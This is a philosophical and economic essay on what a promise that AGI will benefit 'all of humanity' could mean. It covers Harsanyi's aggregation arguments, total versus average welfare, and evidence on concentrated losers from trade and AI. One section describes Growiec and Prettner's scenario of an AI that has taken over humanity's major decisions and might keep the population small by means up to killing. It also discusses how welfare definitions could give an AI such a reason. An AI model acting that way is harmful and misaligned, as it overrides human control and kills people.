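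Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, considered how someone would judge a society if she had an equal chance of being any of its members. His later, fuller version of the argument, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, has three assumptions. The first is that one prospect is morally better than another exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer with that equal chance would prefer it. The second is that, because she is rational, she obeys expected utility theory. The third is that, because she is sympathetic, she imagines each person's life with that person's own tastes and ranks prospects within that life by what is good for that person.

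In a society of *n* people, the observer has a 1/*n* chance of being each person. She therefore values an outcome at (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, where *u*₁ is the utility of being the first person and so on. This is average utility, so she prefers whichever outcome has the higher average. If the population is fixed, that outcome also has the higher total.

Suppose for the moment that the welfare points in the ten-person case are also utilities. Plan A offers the observer a nine-in-ten chance of 60 and a one-in-ten chance of 20, for an expected value of 56. Plan B offers 54 for certain. She picks A, knowing that she might turn out to be the tenth person. The developer can then tell the tenth person that she would have chosen A too if she hadn't known who she was. This is a better answer than telling her that other people gained more than she lost.

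But she may never have faced a one-in-ten risk. If everyone knew that the plan would harm illustrators and she was the only illustrator, her chance of losing was close to certain from the start. The observer's ignorance is meant to ensure impartiality, and it doesn't describe anyone's actual prospects.

### From everyone's prospects to a sum

In 1955 Harsanyi published a second argument, which needs no imaginary observer. He assumed that what is good for each individual and what is good for society both obey expected utility theory, and he connected the two with a principle that economists call ex ante Pareto ("ex ante" means judged before the outcome is known). In its strong form, a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society. From these assumptions it follows that the social value of an outcome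 is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ,

with every weight *a* greater than zero. (Harsanyi's original version assumed only that society is indifferent when everyone is, which doesn't guarantee positive weights.)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little mathematics. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility scale that runs from 0 for their worst possible outcome to 1 for their best, and society's scale is 0 when both get their worst. Let *α* be the social value of giving Ann her best and Bob his worst, and let *β* be the social value of the reverse.

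Now suppose Ann gets an apple, which has utility *a* for her, while Bob gets his worst outcome. For Ann, the apple is as good as a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability *a* and her worst otherwise. Bob gets his worst either way. Since both of them are indifferent between the apple and the gamble, society must be too, so the apple has the same social value as the gamble, which is *aα*. By the same reasoning, giving Bob a strawberry with utility *s* while Ann gets her worst has a social value of *sβ*.

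The last step compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them their worst outcome. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his worst outcome, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann her worst outcome. Both tosses give Ann a half chance of her apple and Bob a half chance of his strawberry, so each is indifferent between them, and society must be too. If *x* is the social value of giving both of them their fruit, the first toss is worth ½*x* and the second is worth ½*aα* + ½*sβ*. Therefore *x* = *aα* + *sβ*, which is a weighted sum. The proof assumes that every combination of individual outcomes is possible, but the result depends mostly on the other assumptions.

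Defenders of the each-person reading should find this argument harder to dismiss than the first, because it starts from a principle they probably accept, that a change is an improvement if it improves every person's prospects. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about what a powerful AI should aim at, warns that an AI can make a choice that is bad for everyone in the population if it obeys expected utility theory but doesn't rank outcomes by adding up people's utilities.

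Two of the premises can be disputed. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first coin toss because Ann and Bob will be lucky or unlucky together, whereas the second always leaves one of them with only a coconut. Greaves accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto. Others doubt that society should obey the independence axiom. If two equally ill patients need the only dose of a medicine, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than just giving it to one of them, but in expected utility theory a toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either outcome.

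There is also a gap between Harsanyi's conclusion about which outcomes are better and a promise to benefit everyone. A person can agree that Plan A produces the better outcome and still deny that it benefits everyone, just as she can think a war was worth fighting without claiming that it benefited the soldiers who died. Harsanyi's arguments show at most that a promise about total or average welfare would be a good one to make. They help us interpret the developers' words only if we suppose that the developers meant to promise the best outcome.

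### Why the weights should be equal

The aggregation theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose society gives the tenth person's utility a weight of 4 and everyone else's a weight of 1. Plan A then has a weighted value of 90 − 120 = −30 compared with doing nothing, while Plan B has a value of 36 + 16 = 52. These weights are consistent with the theorem, and a developer who used them would have to reject Plan A.

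Equal weights require two further assumptions. One person's welfare must be comparable with another's, and the principle of impartiality must hold, so that swapping Ann's and Bob's welfare levels makes no difference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, given the theorem and these assumptions, Ann's and Bob's utilities for the same level of welfare can differ only by a constant. The constant cancels out when we compare outcomes, which leaves an unweighted sum.

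Harsanyi didn't think he needed an extra assumption. In a passage that appears in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, he derives the arithmetical mean of everyone's utilities from "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". But assuming an equal probability is what gives everyone equal weight. An observer who was more likely to be a shareholder than a street vendor would give the shareholder more weight.

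Comparing people's welfare is also a practical problem. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which of his friends would enjoy it most. We make such judgements all the time, and he thought that philosophers and economists had exaggerated the difficulty. Ng also defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, arguing that economists can't deal with questions of distribution without them. Harsanyi conceded that we should expect significant errors, especially about people from very different cultural and social backgrounds. This is a problem for a company in California that wants to add up the welfare of humanity, though a comparison can be mistaken and still be meaningful.

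### Do Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare?

The best-known objection to Harsanyi comes from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's utilities come from how people rank gambles, and nothing in his theorems shows that these utilities measure welfare. Someone with twice the utility need not have twice the welfare. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's result contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" for a utilitarian to add up. Weymark adds that even the use of a sum is partly a convention. If we rescaled everyone's utilities, say by squaring positive numbers, the same social ranking would no longer be given by a simple sum.

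The difference can change the verdict. The table considers an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, and she is more cautious about welfare in each successive row. The middle column gives the guaranteed level of welfare that she would find just as good as Plan A. For comparison, Plan B guarantees 54 and doing nothing guarantees 50.

| Utility of having welfare *w* | Guaranteed welfare as good as Plan A | Preferred plan |
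|---|---|---|
| *w* | 56.0 | A |
| √*w* | 55.0 | A |
| log *w* | 53.8 | B |
| −1/*w* | 50.0 | B |

All four observers satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, but only the first maximises total welfare. The others are prioritarians, who hold that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. So Sen and Weymark's objection seriously damages the strong aggregate reading, which demands the highest possible total. It does less damage to the weak reading, because even the observer in the third row thinks Plan A is better than nothing. Only the extremely cautious observer in the fourth row is indifferent between Plan A and nothing.

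One reply is that the first row is correct, so the value of a gamble for a person is its expected welfare. Philosophers call this Bernoulli's hypothesis. But it implies that a guaranteed life at 50 is no better for someone than a coin toss between a life at 0 and a life at 100, and most people would surely take the guarantee. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Harsanyi's theorem and impartiality together imply that everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. That seems a weak reason to accept that the coin toss is as good as the guarantee.

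Greaves replies that before expected utility theory, words such as "welfare" and "happiness" had no precise scale. People could say that one life went better than another, but not exactly how much better. Similarly, "twice the size" has no exact meaning for boxes until we decide whether size means length or volume. If she is right, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague word precise, not confusing his utilities with some other quantity called welfare, and the dispute is a "semantic storm in a teacup". Sen, however, thought he could grasp welfare differences through introspection, without considering gambles.

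If Greaves is right, the sum becomes easier to defend but harder to calculate, because the numbers in the ten-person case would have to reflect the risks people should be willing to take. For the tenth person, a fall from 50 to 20 is three times as large as a rise from 50 to 60, so the gamble would be worth taking if the chance of the fall were no more than one in four. If losing a livelihood is so bad that even a one-in-ten chance of it would not be worth taking for the same gain, then the loss is more than nine times the size of the gain, and Plan A lowers the total. A developer couldn't show that total welfare had risen by pointing to higher incomes, because it would first have to know how bad the losses were on this scale.

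Fleurbaey and Mongin instead begin with a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by their total welfare. They assume that her ranking can be extended to gambles while obeying expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. Under some technical conditions, they prove that her welfare numbers must match the utilities that represent people's rankings of gambles. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers. This answers Sen's complaint that there was no independent measure of welfare, but it doesn't show that the weights are equal. Sceptics can also deny that a utilitarian's ranking has such an extension to gambles, which is very close to what Sen doubted.

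### An early attempt from inside OpenAI

While working at OpenAI, Cullen O'Keefe (2020) tried to spell out its mission in partly utilitarian terms. His series of blog posts, "AI Benefits", looked for ways a developer could do good beyond what markets would provide anyway. He wrote that OpenAI's mission had made him pay more attention to this question, but he published the posts on his personal blog, so they are evidence of how one employee understood the task, not of company policy.

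In *AI Benefits Post 2*, O'Keefe made "simply maximizing wellbeing" the foremost objective of a plan for distributing AI's benefits. This is close to the strong aggregate reading, and he saw that it differs from maximising revenue. Companies respond to willingness to pay, which depends on how much money people have as well as how much they stand to gain. A rich traveller might pay $500 for an AI system that plans slightly better holidays, while a poor farmer can afford only $5 for one that diagnoses crop disease and saves her harvest. The first product earns a hundred times as much per customer, but the second probably does more for welfare. Like Bentham, O'Keefe expected extra income to add less to people's wellbeing as they get richer, and he concluded that anyone trying to maximise wellbeing must care about distribution.

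However, he also had secondary goals besides maximising wellbeing. These include respect for people's autonomy, democratic decision-making and equality, by which he meant that the benefits should be distributed "fairly and broadly". In reply to a reader, he wrote that he liked the idea of maximising years of healthy life but was uneasy about a very powerful AI benefactor imposing that goal on the world by itself. He also linked the Charter's phrase "for the benefit of all" to equality rather than to maximising wellbeing.

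## When do total and average welfare disagree?

Total and average welfare rank Plans A and B the same way because both plans involve ten people, and dividing two totals by the same number doesn't change their order. This is true even if the plans involve different people. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguishes choices that affect only who will exist from choices that also affect how many people will exist. Total and average welfare can rank outcomes differently only when the number of people depends on the choice.

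AGI could easily affect how many people there are, for instance by curing diseases or changing how many children people want. A developer that promised to raise welfare would then have to say whether it meant total or average welfare.

### Births and deaths

Suppose the ten people each have a welfare of 50, and a developer's technology leads to two extra births without affecting anyone else. If the newcomers are each at 20, the total rises from 500 to 540 but the average falls from 50 to 45. In general, an extra person raises the total if her welfare is above zero, but raises the average only if it is above everyone else's average.

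Zero here stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. When the population is fixed, its position doesn't affect how the plans rank by total, because taking 30 points off everyone's score takes 300 points off the total under every plan. But if the number of people can change, it can affect the ranking. If lives only became worth living at 30 on the original scale, the newcomers would count as −10 each and lower the total. They would lower the average wherever zero was. So a developer who wants to promise a higher total would have to know how good a life must be to be worth living.

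Total and average welfare can also disagree when someone dies. Under Plan A, the tenth person ends up at 20. If she then dies, the total for the living falls from 560 to 540, but their average rises from 56 to 60. The developer's results look better on average because the average no longer includes the person it harmed.

Grill (2023) points out in *The Sum of Averages* that a death can raise the average by removing a badly off person only if we average people's welfare at a given moment. If we instead average the welfare of whole lives, the dead stay in the calculation. Suppose ten people's whole-life scores average 56, and the tenth person's early death cuts hers from 20 to 12. The average falls to 55.2. An early death raises the whole-life average only if the person's remaining years would have been bad for her, and in that case it is less strange to say that dying earlier would have been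 better. But income statistics usually cover people who are alive at the time, so they could still improve because poor people had died. Averaging over whole lives also leaves out people who never exist. If the tenth person had never been born, the average would be 60 on either method.

### The repugnant conclusion

In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick complained that many utilitarians had overlooked population size. He argued that if extra people would be happy on the whole, a utilitarian must weigh their happiness against whatever happiness everyone else would lose. He concluded that the best population size is the one at which the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. In *Utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) counts this as one of Sidgwick's errors.

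Ten billion people with a welfare of 50 each have a total welfare of 500 billion. If 600 billion people had a welfare of 1 each, so that their lives were barely worth living, their total would be 600 billion. On the total view, the second world is better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and it holds however good the lives in the smaller population are, because a large enough number of people can always make up the difference. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) compares the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which could contain more milk than a smaller number of full bottles.

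Some defenders of the total view reply that people recoil from the conclusion only because they can't imagine such large numbers. Parfit answered that we don't have to imagine a number to believe that no number would be enough.

A stronger defence reaches the same conclusion without assuming that totals matter. Suppose there are ten people at 50, and we add ten more at 30 whose existence affects nobody else. Adding them doesn't seem to make things worse, since their lives are worth living. If all twenty people could be at 42 instead, the total would rise from 800 to 840, the average would rise from 40 to 42, and the inequality would disappear, which seems to be an improvement. If both judgements are right, twenty people at 42 are better than ten at 50, and repeating the two steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. But evening out the welfare takes 8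 points from each of the original ten, so a promise to benefit each of them would rule out that step, even if the resulting world were better.

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, argues that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough reason to reject a theory. The signatories don't collectively endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about why the implication isn't decisive. Some doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a specific context, which would be a problem for anyone trying to calculate total welfare.

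### Why few philosophers accept the average

Harsanyi's observer prefers whichever society has the higher average welfare, so she would choose ten billion people at 50 over 600 billion at 1 and avoid the result in Parfit's example. But she would also choose one person at 51 over ten billion people at 50.

On the average view, it can even be better to create miserable lives than good ones. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 50, and the only options are to add one person at −10, whose life is worse than nothing, or ten people at 30, whose lives are good. Adding the miserable person lowers the average to about 44.5, while adding the ten good lives lowers it to 40. The average view therefore favours adding the miserable person, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

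The average view gives even stranger results when everyone's life is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes a world with only one person, who is constantly tortured. On the average view, that world is worse than one where millions of people each suffer very slightly less than she does. Objections like this explain the near consensus against the average view. *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* challenges that consensus.

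Ranking populations by average welfare doesn't fully avoid the repugnant conclusion either. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that no plausible theory does, because similar cases arise when we add people to an existing population. Suppose a thousand people have already lived, with an average welfare of zero. Adding ten people at 50 would raise the average to about 0.5, while adding 10,000 people at 1 would raise it to about 0.9. Someone who wants the highest average must prefer the 10,000 lives that are barely worth living.

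### An AI that could choose the population

People can easily overstate how often these problems affect real decisions. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears quote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's warning that the choice between total and average wellbeing "will make a great difference" to its conclusions. Budolfson and Spears disagree, partly because governments can do little to change population size quickly. They cite projections that the population in 2050 will most likely be about 10 billion, and that it would be about 9 billion if birth and death rates had moved immediately to levels that would eventually stabilise it. No feasible policy could bring about even that change.

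A sufficiently powerful AI might not face the same limits. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first posted in 2025, consider an AI that has taken over the world's most important decisions and is trying to maximise human welfare. They write down a general social welfare function for it. At any moment, the value of a society of N people with consumption levels c₁, c₂, …, cₙ is

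N^ν × u([c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + cₙ^μ]^(1/μ)),

where u converts consumption into utility. The AI adds up these values over time, giving less weight to later years and allowing for the chance that humanity has died out.

The parameter ν, the population elasticity, determines how much population size matters. If the population doubles and the utility term stays the same, the value doubles when ν is 1, rises by about 41% when ν is ½, and doesn't change when ν is 0. The parameter μ controls inequality aversion. When μ is 1, only the sum of consumption matters, and lower values of μ penalise unequal consumption more heavily. Growiec and Prettner call the function Benthamite when both parameters are 1, which corresponds roughly to total welfare. They call it Millian, after John Stuart Mill, when μ is 1 and ν is 0, which corresponds roughly to average welfare.

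The correspondence is only rough because the formula adds up consumption before converting it into utility. When μ is 1, an extra pound for a billionaire counts as much as an extra pound for a farmer, although Bentham thought it would do the farmer more good.

If the population grows at a fixed rate whatever the AI does, choosing between the two functions amounts to choosing a discount rate, the rate at which later welfare loses weight. With population growth of 1% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the Benthamite function ranks plans exactly as the Millian function would with a discount rate of 2%. The two can still rank plans differently at the same discount rate, because the Millian function averages welfare separately at each date and so gives no extra weight to a century with more people.

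The choice between total and average welfare matters much more if the AI can control the population and redistribute consumption freely. Growiec and Prettner warn that the outcomes would then be "vastly different". A Benthamite AI would bring about the repugnant conclusion, while a Millian one would have reason to keep the population small, by means ranging from birth control "to outright killing". The second warning assumes that the AI measures consumption per person. If it measured only total consumption, as in the formula above, it would gain nothing by removing people, though in a fully automated economy it would lose nothing either.

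Growiec and Prettner cite Grill for the Millian approach, but Grill designed his version to prevent early deaths from counting as improvements. He assigns each person's lifetime welfare to the year in which her life begins, averages within each year, and adds up the averages. He illustrates why the assignment matters with two people born at the same time. One lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other has a lifetime welfare of 50 if she lives to 80 and 48 if she dies at 70. If each person's lifetime welfare counted in every year of that person's life, the early death would raise the sum of the yearly averages from 5,600 to 5,730, because the second person would lower the average for ten fewer years. Counting each life only in its first year prevents this. An AI using a slightly different definition of average welfare could therefore have a reason to kill people that it would not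 have under Grill's definition.

Growiec and Prettner add that no choice of parameters will match everyone's values. They write that "bad outcomes for many people are still plausible" even if the AI's goals are broadly aligned with people's.

### Whose welfare goes into the sum

Sidgwick also asked "who the 'all' are" whose happiness a utilitarian should promote. He thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, and believed that Bentham and Mill agreed. OpenAI's mission covers only humans, which makes a large difference if AI systems can have welfare of their own.

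In *Group prioritarianism* (2024), the philosopher Frank Hong imagines AI systems that are far better than people at turning resources into welfare. He supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten such systems, each with 100 times the human's welfare. On the total view, we should then give all the resources to the AI systems. Hong leaves open whether AI can have welfare at all, so the argument concerns only what would follow if it could.

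Average welfare, like total welfare, can favor replacing humans with AI systems. Suppose there are 100 humans, each with a welfare of 50. Replacing one of them with ten AI systems, each with a welfare of 5,000, raises the total from 5,000 to 54,950 and the average from 50 to about 504. Each further replacement raises both measures again, until there are no humans left.

Hong's own solution is to treat humans and AI systems as separate groups and to count each additional unit of a group's welfare for less as the group's total grows. How much this helps humans depends on the formula. If a group's contribution is the square root of its total welfare, humans should get about 0.1% of the resources, but if the formula uses the logarithm instead, they should get half. Either way, his theory protects humanity as a group but doesn't guarantee anything to a particular human, because he adds up welfare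 within each group.

A developer that promises to benefit humanity can avoid the problem more simply by counting only human welfare. Replacing one of 100 humans, each with a welfare of 50, then lowers the total from 5,000 to 4,950. But the average for the remaining 99 is still 50, so a developer aiming at average human welfare would have no reason to object. It could keep replacing people until only one was left, and the average would still be 50.

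### Which version fits "all of humanity"?

The developers' language is closer to a claim about average welfare. Altman and Pachocki write about longer lives and higher incomes, and the mission statements don't promise a larger population. It would be odd to say that AGI had benefited all of humanity because it led to the births of two people with a welfare of 20, when the ten people who already existed were no better off.

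If AGI killed the poorest tenth of humanity, it would raise the average for the survivors, but nobody would say it had benefited all of humanity. A plausible average view would have to count only humans and average over whole lives, so that the dead were still included. Even then, it would rate a thousand people at a welfare level of 50 as just as good as eight billion at 50. The total view accounts better for that kind of loss, but it implies the repugnant conclusion.

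Neither version requires that every person benefit, as Plan A showed. In a fixed population, total and average welfare can't rise unless at least one person gains, but this guarantee fails when the population can change. If a population grows from ten people at 50 to twenty at 30, the total rises from 500 to 600, although each of the original ten loses 20 points. Whether the other ten have benefited depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. *Population Ethics* explains that some philosophers deny this. The average can rise without anyone gaining. Nine people at 50 and one at 20 have an average of 47. If the tenth person had never existed, the average would have been 50, but the other nine would have been no better off.

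## When do large overall gains come with concentrated losers?

Suppose a new technology raises the welfare of 990,000 people from 50 to 51 and lowers the welfare of 10,000 others from 50 to 10. The winners gain 990,000 points in total and the losers lose 400,000, so total welfare rises by 590,000 points and average welfare by 0.59. As under Plan A, the average doesn't show that anyone lost.

The fewer the losers, the more each of them can lose without reducing the total. In the ten-person case, with nine winners and one loser, the total rises unless the loser loses at least nine times as much as each winner gains. The limit is 99 times if one person in a hundred loses, and 999 times if one in a thousand does. Median welfare, the welfare of the person in the middle of the ranking, doesn't show the losses either. In the million-person example it rises from 50 to 51, which is more than the average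 rises.

Economic change often brings large overall gains and concentrated losses because people buy thousands of things, but most earn their living by selling only one, their labour. When a product gets cheaper to make, everyone who buys it gains a little. The people who used to make it may lose most of their income, especially if their skills are of little use elsewhere or their whole town did the same work.

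### Which losses break a promise to each person?

Someone can fall behind other people and still gain. Suppose cheap imports raise everyone's welfare by 5 points, but lower wages reduce furniture workers' welfare by 3 points. The furniture workers lose 3 points relative to everyone else, yet they are still 2 points better off than they would have been without the imports. If lower wages reduce their welfare by 8 points instead, they end up 3 points worse off, an absolute loss. Only the absolute loss breaks a promise to benefit each person. A researcher who compares furniture workers with other workers will find the 3-point or 8-point relative loss, but not the 5-point gain, because both groups received it.

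It also matters how long a loss lasts. Someone who loses 30 points for two years and then gains 10 points for the next 38 comes out well ahead over her life, while someone who loses 30 points for all 40 years does not. During the first two years, their situations would look the same.

### Chinese imports and American jobs

The growth of Chinese exports is one of the best-documented cases of an overall gain with concentrated losers. Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of American spending in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. Over roughly the same period, the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell by a third.

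To find out how far the first caused the second, Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared local labour markets across the United States in *The China Syndrome* (2013). Areas that made toys, shoes or furniture faced far more Chinese competition than others, so the economists measured each area's exposure by the industries it started with. But American imports from China could also have grown because American demand was growing, which would have helped local employers. To isolate the part of the increase that came from China's own expansion, the economists used the growth in other rich countries' imports from China.

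They then compared an area at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2007, the more exposed area lost an extra 4.5% of its manufacturing workers. The share of its population in work fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and average weekly earnings by an extra 0.8%. More people there claimed unemployment, disability and other benefits. In their main estimate, Chinese competition explained a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

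These are relative losses. The comparison doesn't measure how much everyone gained from cheaper goods, so it can't show whether the exposed areas were worse off than they would have been without the imports. Answering that requires a model of the whole economy.

In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2018) built a trade model with 38 countries, 50 American states and 22 sectors. Households in it choose where to work and in which industry, and changing either is difficult. They ran the model once with China's actual productivity growth from 2000 to 2007 and once without it. In the model, Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 American manufacturing jobs, but cheaper goods more than made up for this, and American welfare rose by 0.2%. The effects on welfare ranged from a loss of about 0.8% to a gain of about 1% across more than a thousand labour markets, each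 made up of one industry in one state.

Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi (2023), in *Slicing the Pie*, reached a similar result with a different model. The China shock raised average welfare, but some groups lost as much as four times the average gain. A plausible allowance for inequality aversion barely changed the overall gain, so someone with a moderate dislike of inequality would still count the shock as a net gain, at least when comparing groups this large. Their groups are whole local labour markets. A laid-off machinist and a dentist who buys cheaper furniture count as one group if they live in the same area, so the calculation leaves out the gap between them.

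The same is true of the 0.8% loss in the first model. That loss is small, but it is a single figure for everyone in a labour market, including those who kept their jobs.

Such models may also understate the losses. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that incomes in different parts of the United States diverged much more than standard trade models predict. Even after they added generous estimates of what consumers gained from cheaper goods, average real income appears to have fallen in absolute terms in a substantial fraction of local areas. For the country as a whole, they judged the benefits positive but small.

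Economists broadly agree that the United States gained a little from trade with China, but they disagree about how many places lost outright. The trade benefited Americans on the weak aggregate reading but not on the each-person reading, since an area's average income can't fall unless somebody there is worse off.

The pattern varied by country. Job losses were especially large in the United States and Britain, whose imports from China grew sharply without a comparable rise in exports. Germany and Switzerland sold much more to China and lost fewer jobs. In Japan, areas that specialised in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs, because local firms bought Chinese parts and exported more. How concentrated the losses are depends partly on whether the change also creates demand for what the losers can make.

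### Places that recovered and people who didn't

The exposed areas' losses would have mattered much less if those areas had recovered within a few years. To see whether they had, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers through census and earnings records from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the exposed areas more than regained the jobs they had lost, mostly in services such as health care, education, shops and restaurants.

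But most of those jobs went to young adults who had been too young to work when the shock began and to immigrants in their first American jobs, not to the people who had lost the old ones. Many of the new jobs were in relatively low-paying industries.

The original manufacturing workers did worse. In an area with one standard deviation more exposure (a typical amount by which areas differed), their employment rate was almost one percentage point lower by 2010. Most of the gap had closed by 2019, but Autor and colleagues found that these workers never fully recovered their lost earnings. Workers who had started in the top third of earners had nearly caught up by 2019, but those who had started in the bottom third were less likely to have a job at all, mainly because fewer of them had moved up into well-paid work.

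Manufacturing workers in exposed areas became less likely to work elsewhere, although economists had expected displaced workers to move to places with better prospects. This is a problem for models in which workers adjust by moving, including the one that produced the 0.2% gain. If people are less mobile than that model assumes, it probably underestimates the worst losses.

Counting jobs in each town would have shown a full recovery by the late 2010s. But a machinist who was 45 in 2000 was 64 by 2019, and if his earnings never recovered, the shock lasted for the rest of his working life. A developer who cited a rebound in employment as evidence that AI had benefited everyone would face the same problem, because the new jobs could all have gone to people other than those who lost theirs.

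In their review of earlier research, Autor and colleagues cite evidence that import competition did harm beyond lower pay, increasing child poverty and deaths linked to risky behaviour, at least up to 2007. A sum of welfare includes both early deaths and what consumers save on cheaper goods, but a measure of real income includes only the savings.

### Can a lost job cost someone for life?

Trade is only one cause of such losses. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers were in trouble. In the long run, these workers lost about 25% of their annual earnings compared with similar workers who kept their jobs. Autor and colleagues cite this finding as an early sign of the effects Chinese competition would have.

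Laid-off workers lose much more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter (2011) studied American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs. Over the following decades, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. A technology that displaces many people at once could itself push unemployment that high, whereas the same number of layoffs spread over twenty years might not.

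These figures compare displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs, so they also leave out any gains that both groups shared. But few technologies have lowered consumer prices enough to make up for losing a quarter of one's pay.

### Did early industrialisation leave British workers behind?

Industrialisation made Britain far richer in the long run, and people often cite it to show that workers eventually share in the gains from new technology, but those gains may have taken decades to reach them. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. He calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s.

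Historians still disagree about how bad the pause was. In the 1980s, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein later produced a series showing much slower growth, which Allen uses. Gregory Clark has since argued that wages grew faster than Feinstein found. Much of the dispute concerns the prices workers paid for food, rent and clothing, for which records are patchy.

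Even on the gloomy figures, the average worker's wages rose, but more slowly than output, so the loss was only relative. That average includes people who did much worse. Handloom weavers had earned good money while spinning machines supplied them with cheap yarn, but their earnings collapsed as power looms spread.

Sixty years is longer than most people's working lives. An economist can call this period a pause because wages grew quickly afterwards, but a weaver who was 30 in 1810 would have been 60 by the time that growth began.

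### What is AI worth to the people who use it?

The evidence on AI is much newer, and it is stronger on the gains than on the losses. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,900 American users of tools such as ChatGPT whether they would give up all of these tools for a month in return for money. They offered each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They then used the share who accepted each amount to estimate consumer surplus, which is what access is worth to users beyond what they pay for it.

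In March 2026, the average user would have wanted $124.50 to go without AI for a month. Across 115 million users, this comes to about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The average user's valuation had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

The average user's valuation is far higher than the typical user's. Half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% turned down even $500. If every user valued it at the median, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year rather than $172 billion. More than nine-tenths of the estimated benefit therefore depends on people who value AI more than the typical user does. The estimate also assumes that 44% of adults under 65 don't use generative AI, so it counts no direct benefit for them.

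There are other reasons to treat the figure with caution. People answering a survey may not behave as they say they would, and someone who can't imagine a year without AI may still be happy to skip a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their analysis of welfare is incomplete. It leaves out companies' profits, lost wages, and effects such as addiction and lost expertise.

As a rough comparison, if AI eliminated three million jobs that paid $50,000 a year and none of the workers found other work, they would lose $150 billion a year, less than the $172 billion that users gain. Americans would be better off overall in dollars, although the median user would gain about $138 a year and each displaced worker would lose more than 360 times as much. Total welfare could still fall, since losing a whole income usually hurts far more than many small benefits help.

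### Are young workers losing out?

Nothing on that scale has happened so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 4%. The paper finds no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

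Workers aged 22 to 25 are an exception. Between 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers put the shortfall at 19%, meaning that employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

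The 19% is a relative figure, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Even the 11% fall is only a change from 2022 to 2026, whereas the loss that matters for the promise is relative to a 2026 in which AI had not been developed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Some of the differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT was released. The differences shrink when they account for education, and are larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, cite a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh that found hiring for exposed entry-level jobs had begun to weaken before ChatGPT. If so, something else must have started the decline, though AI could still have made it worse.

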